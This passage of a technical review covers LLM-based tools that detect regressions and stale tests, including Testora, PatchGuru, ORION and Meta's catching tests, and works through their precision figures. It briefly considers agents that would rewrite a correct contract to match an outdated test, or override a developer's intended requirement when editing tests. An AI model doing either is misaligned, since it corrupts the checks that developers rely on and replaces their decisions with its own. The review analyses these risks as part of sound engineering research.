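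*Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) warns that an incomplete precondition leads to spurious bug reports. If the shop's contract didn't rule out negative totals, for instance, a tool could report a fault for an order that nobody can place. *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) found that asking models for full contracts instead of postconditions alone produced up to 18.5% more specifications that caught all the known bugs. It also found that checking contracts with a fixed set of inputs makes them look more complete than they are.

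Existing tests can help to check a contract, but they can also mislead. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 wrote postconditions for programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The postconditions were sometimes wrong or too weak, and the verifier accepted them because the code satisfied them, but the tests exposed the problem. In the shop example, though, the outdated test at 50 would contradict a correct contract with a threshold of 60. An agent that always trusted the test would change the contract to match it and lose the only sign that the test was outdated.

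Amrollahi and colleagues took six bugs from SWE-bench projects and wrote formal specifications that distinguish the faulty code from the developers' fixes, which the projects' own tests could not do. This is good evidence that contracts can describe behaviour that real test suites miss. But the bugs were already known, so it doesn't show that anyone would have written the right specifications beforehand.

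### Testora and the pull request's description

*Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle* (Pradel, 2025) presents Testora, a tool that looks for regressions, which are changes that break something that used to work. Testora uses the text of a pull request without turning it into a contract.

Testora first prompts a language model for up to 40 short programs that use the changed code, half of them typical uses and half corner cases. It runs each one on the code from before and after the pull request and compares the outputs. If they differ, it repeats the run to rule out random variation and trims the program to the lines needed to reproduce the difference.

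The model then receives the test, both outputs, the code change, and the pull request's title, description, commit messages and discussion. It answers five questions: whether the difference is noteworthy, whether it could be random, whether the test uses only public functions, whether the inputs are legal, and whether the difference matches what the developer intended. Testora reports a problem only if all five answers indicate one.

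In one case, a SciPy pull request was described as adding support for another array type to a function that calculates entropy, but it also changed the function's result for the same data from 2.3588 to 2.5285. Nothing in the description explained the different result, so Testora reported the change. The developers later confirmed and fixed the bug.

Pradel labelled 164 differences by hand, 25 of them as unintended. Using GPT-4o-mini, Testora found 60% of the unintended differences with 58% precision. When the model answered only the question about intent, it found 91% of them, but precision fell to 24%.

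Testora found 19 regressions across several batches of pull requests from four Python projects. It also found 11 cases where a change had accidentally fixed a bug. Thirteen of the regressions were still in the latest code. Developers confirmed ten of these and had fixed eight by March 2025. Checking a pull request took 12.3 minutes on average and cost $0.003 in model fees.

Testora looks for faults in production code. Pradel didn't evaluate it on stale tests, so the idea that it could help find them is an inference. An agent could keep the intended differences in behaviour, which Testora discards, and look for existing tests that should check them. For example, if delivery on an order of 50 used to cost 5 but is now free, and the description includes this change, the difference is intended.

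Pradel's percentages imply that Testora correctly reported 15 of the 25 unintended differences and wrongly reported about 11 of the 139 others. It didn't report the remaining 138 or so, and was right not to for 128 of them (93%). That is only 8 percentage points above the share of all differences that were intended (85%). The unreported differences also include trivial changes in wording and unrealistic inputs, which an agent would have to filter out before it edited any tests.

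Finding the differences may be harder than judging them. In one part of the study, Testora found a difference in only 100 of the 525 pull requests it examined in detail, and in none of the 160 from Keras. Pradel notes that most code changes are meant to change behaviour in some way, so Testora probably missed many intended changes. An agent that relied on it would miss the tests affected by those changes.

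### Contracts that separate changed from preserved behaviour

Comparing two versions can't reveal a change that somebody intended but that never happened. Le-Cong, Le and colleagues (2026), in *PatchGuru*, address this by having a model write down what should change before comparing the code. For the shop, their tool might write:

```python
assert new(80, False) == old(80, False)                 # preserved
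assert old(50, False) == 5 and new(50, False) == 0      # changed
```

The second line contains what an agent needs to update a test: an input that matters, the old answer and the new one. If the developer had forgotten to change the code, this line would fail, whereas Testora would be comparing two identical versions.

A pull request to Marshmallow, a Python library for converting data, made it accept file addresses such as `file:///var/storage/somefile.zip`, but not those beginning with `FILE` in capitals. The old version rejected those too, so Testora had no difference to find. PatchGuru first wrote an assertion for lowercase addresses, then extended it to capitals, and the new code failed the extended assertion.

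Le-Cong and colleagues ran PatchGuru on 400 merged pull requests that each changed a single function. It produced usable assertions for 336 of them and issued 39 warnings, of which 24 were correct. Testora, using the same model on the same pull requests, issued 22 warnings, of which 7 were correct. PatchGuru took 8.9 minutes and cost $0.07 per pull request.

They also inserted artificial faults into the code. PatchGuru's assertions caught 70% of them, the projects' own tests caught 58%, and the two together caught 81%. The faults that only the assertions caught made up 23% of the total. The projects' tests could have missed some of these because a test was stale and others because a test was missing, but the study didn't separate the two cases.

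*Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) describes ORION, a tool that can handle changes to several functions. For each function, a model lists the behaviour that must stay the same and the behaviour that should change. The model then writes tests for both lists, and ORION runs them on the old and new code.

Fu and colleagues tried it on 154 pull requests, half of which had introduced a regression:

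| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORION, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 59.0% | 63.6% | 61.3% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.1% | 41.6% | 52.5% |
| Testora, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.9% | 23.4% | 32.4% |
| Codex | 58.3% | 18.2% | 27.7% |

ORION's F1 is the highest, but a tool that flagged every pull request would have an F1 of 67% on this set, with 50% precision and 100% recall. ORION flagged 34 of the 77 pull requests without a known regression, or 44%. In a separate trial on 1,459 recent pull requests, it issued only 28 warnings, whereas a false-alarm rate of 44% would have produced more than 600. It is unclear why the two trials differ. The 28 warnings led to nine bug candidates, and the projects' maintainers confirmed eight.

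Removing parts of ORION gave a more useful result for test maintenance. When the model wrote tests directly from the code change, without the lists of behaviour, recall fell from 64% to 26%. When it had the lists for writing tests but not for the final judgment, F1 fell by only about one point, well within the variation between runs. These contracts seem to have helped mainly with choosing what to test. An agent could likewise use a contract to learn that it needs to test an order of 50, even if it couldn't rely on the contract to settle every dispute.

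### Tests written for one change at Meta

*Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) uses the term "just-in-time test" to mean a test written for a particular code change. Most generated tests are hardening tests, which pass and are added to the suite to protect against later mistakes. A catching test has to fail on the proposed change, so developers either fix the code or throw the test away.

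In the industrial trial by Becker and colleagues, the methods compared generated 22,126 tests in total. Only 231 passed on the old code and failed on the new. The production system ran overnight on changes that another model had rated high risk, because generating so many tests for every change would have cost too much.

A group of language models then judged whether each failure was a real bug, using the test, the error, the code change and a summary of the change's purpose. In a check of 600 cases, more than 98% of the failures rated least likely to be bugs were false alarms. But Becker and colleagues point out that a judge that rejected everything could score that high, because almost all the failures were false alarms. They consider the 70% reduction in human review more important, and they believe the models achieved it without missing any real bugs.

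They also wrote rules for recognising suspicious changes. For example, if a developer says a change only reorganises code or removes unused code, any difference in behaviour is suspicious. The developer's description could also help an agent avoid pointless test edits. A change that only reorganises code may break tests that call a renamed function, but it shouldn't alter what any test expects.

### Letting a model judge the tests that call changed code

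Shang and colleagues propose, but did not test, two ways to find more stale tests. One is to infer contracts from code changes, and the other is to have a model judge the tests that dependency analysis finds. The second is attractive because their simple dependency program found 66% of the affected tests, more than any agent, but also flagged far too many unaffected tests.

On average, the program selected about 2.5 affected tests and 124 unaffected ones per commit. Suppose that a model reads them all, keeps a share k of the affected tests and wrongly keeps a share f of the others. Its precision is then

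precision = 2.5k / (2.5k + 124f)

To reach 50% precision without losing any affected tests (k = 1), the model can keep only 2.5 of the 124 unaffected tests, so its false-alarm rate, f, must be about 2%.

If it managed that, F1 would be about 57%, compared with the agents' average of 48%. Even a perfect judge would reach an F1 of only about 80%, because the dependency program would already have missed a third of the affected tests.

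Two earlier trials, of ReAccept and MAST, give an idea of how close models are to finding outdated tests without a failing run. ReAccept's error rates come from tests already paired with related code. In MAST, which Liu, Mohammadiha and Gay tested at Ericsson, a final model check raised precision from 35.5% to 62.1% and lowered recall from 77.8% to 61.3%. This implies that the check kept about 79% of the correct candidates and 26.5% of the wrong ones.

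| Judge | Affected tests kept | False-alarm rate | Correct flags per commit | False flags per commit | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for 50% precision | 100% | 2% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 50% |
| ReAccept's error rates | 95.4% | 3.1% | 2.4 | 3.8 | 39% |
| MAST's final check | 79% | 26.5% | 2.0 | 33 | 6% |

The last row is probably too pessimistic, because MAST's candidates had already passed other filters, so the wrong ones were harder to reject than most of the 124 would be. ReAccept's row may be too optimistic, because its trial mixed stale tests with breaking ones. Its model also tended to flag a test after any related code change. Written guidance reduced this bias, but it would be especially harmful here because every candidate calls the changed code.

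Running the tests first would remove the breaking ones from the list, leaving the model fewer tests to check but requiring a lower false-alarm rate for the same precision. If one stale test and 124 unaffected ones remain, 50% precision requires a false-alarm rate of about 0.8%.

A contract could make the target easier to reach. Suppose the agent keeps only the tests that break the contract on the old code but still pass, leaving, say, 20 unaffected tests and the one stale test. The model could then reach 50% precision even with a 5% false-alarm rate. This filter would discard tests like the shop's, with orders of 80 and 20, but an agent could find those separately by checking whether any test uses an input that the contract lists as changed.

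### Incomplete descriptions and questions for people

All of these methods depend on somebody having written down what they wanted. In seven of the 24 problems that PatchGuru correctly identified, the code's behaviour was desirable and the pull request description was wrong. The description of one pandas pull request said that the change allowed a certain kind of lookup, but left out that this worked only for data with integer labels. An agent that trusted this text could have written a test for behaviour that nobody intended to support.

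Information missing from a description is sometimes in a linked issue. The Marshmallow description omitted the requirement that file addresses work without a host name, but it linked to an issue that included it. Le-Cong and colleagues therefore have the model read linked issues too. An agent that updates tests should do the same, though reading more text also makes it more likely to encounter an outdated statement.

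Models make mistakes even with a good description. Eight of PatchGuru's 15 false alarms came from unrealistic inputs, and three came from wrong assertions. In two of those three, the model correctly identified what the developers intended but treated it as wrong. This would be a serious fault in an agent that edits tests, because the agent could replace the developers' requirement with its own. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* also lists incomplete context and ambiguous specifications among the causes of wrong assertions.

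An agent could reasonably add an order of 50 to the test with orders of 80 and 20 without asking, and let a reviewer check it later, because the addition contradicts nothing the test already asserts. But changing the test that expects free delivery at 50 to expect a charge of 5 reverses a passing assertion, so the agent should ask first unless it has a clear and recent statement that the threshold is now 60.

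The wording of the question affects how many false alarms a developer will tolerate. According to Becker and colleagues, a value that changed from true to false is easy to judge, but a new order for some items in a large data structure can take far longer. They would accept more false alarms for the first kind of question because each one takes so little time to check.

For stale tests, an agent could ask one question about the rule and apply the answer to every test that depends on it. The answer to "Should an order of 50 still ship free?" would settle all the shop's threshold tests. The tests of the old FREEPOST code need a different question, whether the shop still has to honour the code. Comparing two versions wouldn't prompt anyone to ask it, because the behaviour those tests check hasn't changed.

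A new requirement without a code change raises the same problem. No pull request exists when the shop decides on 60, so Testora, PatchGuru, ORION and Meta's system would not start. To catch this case, an agent would have to run whenever somebody edits the requirements and compare the new text with tests that still pass.
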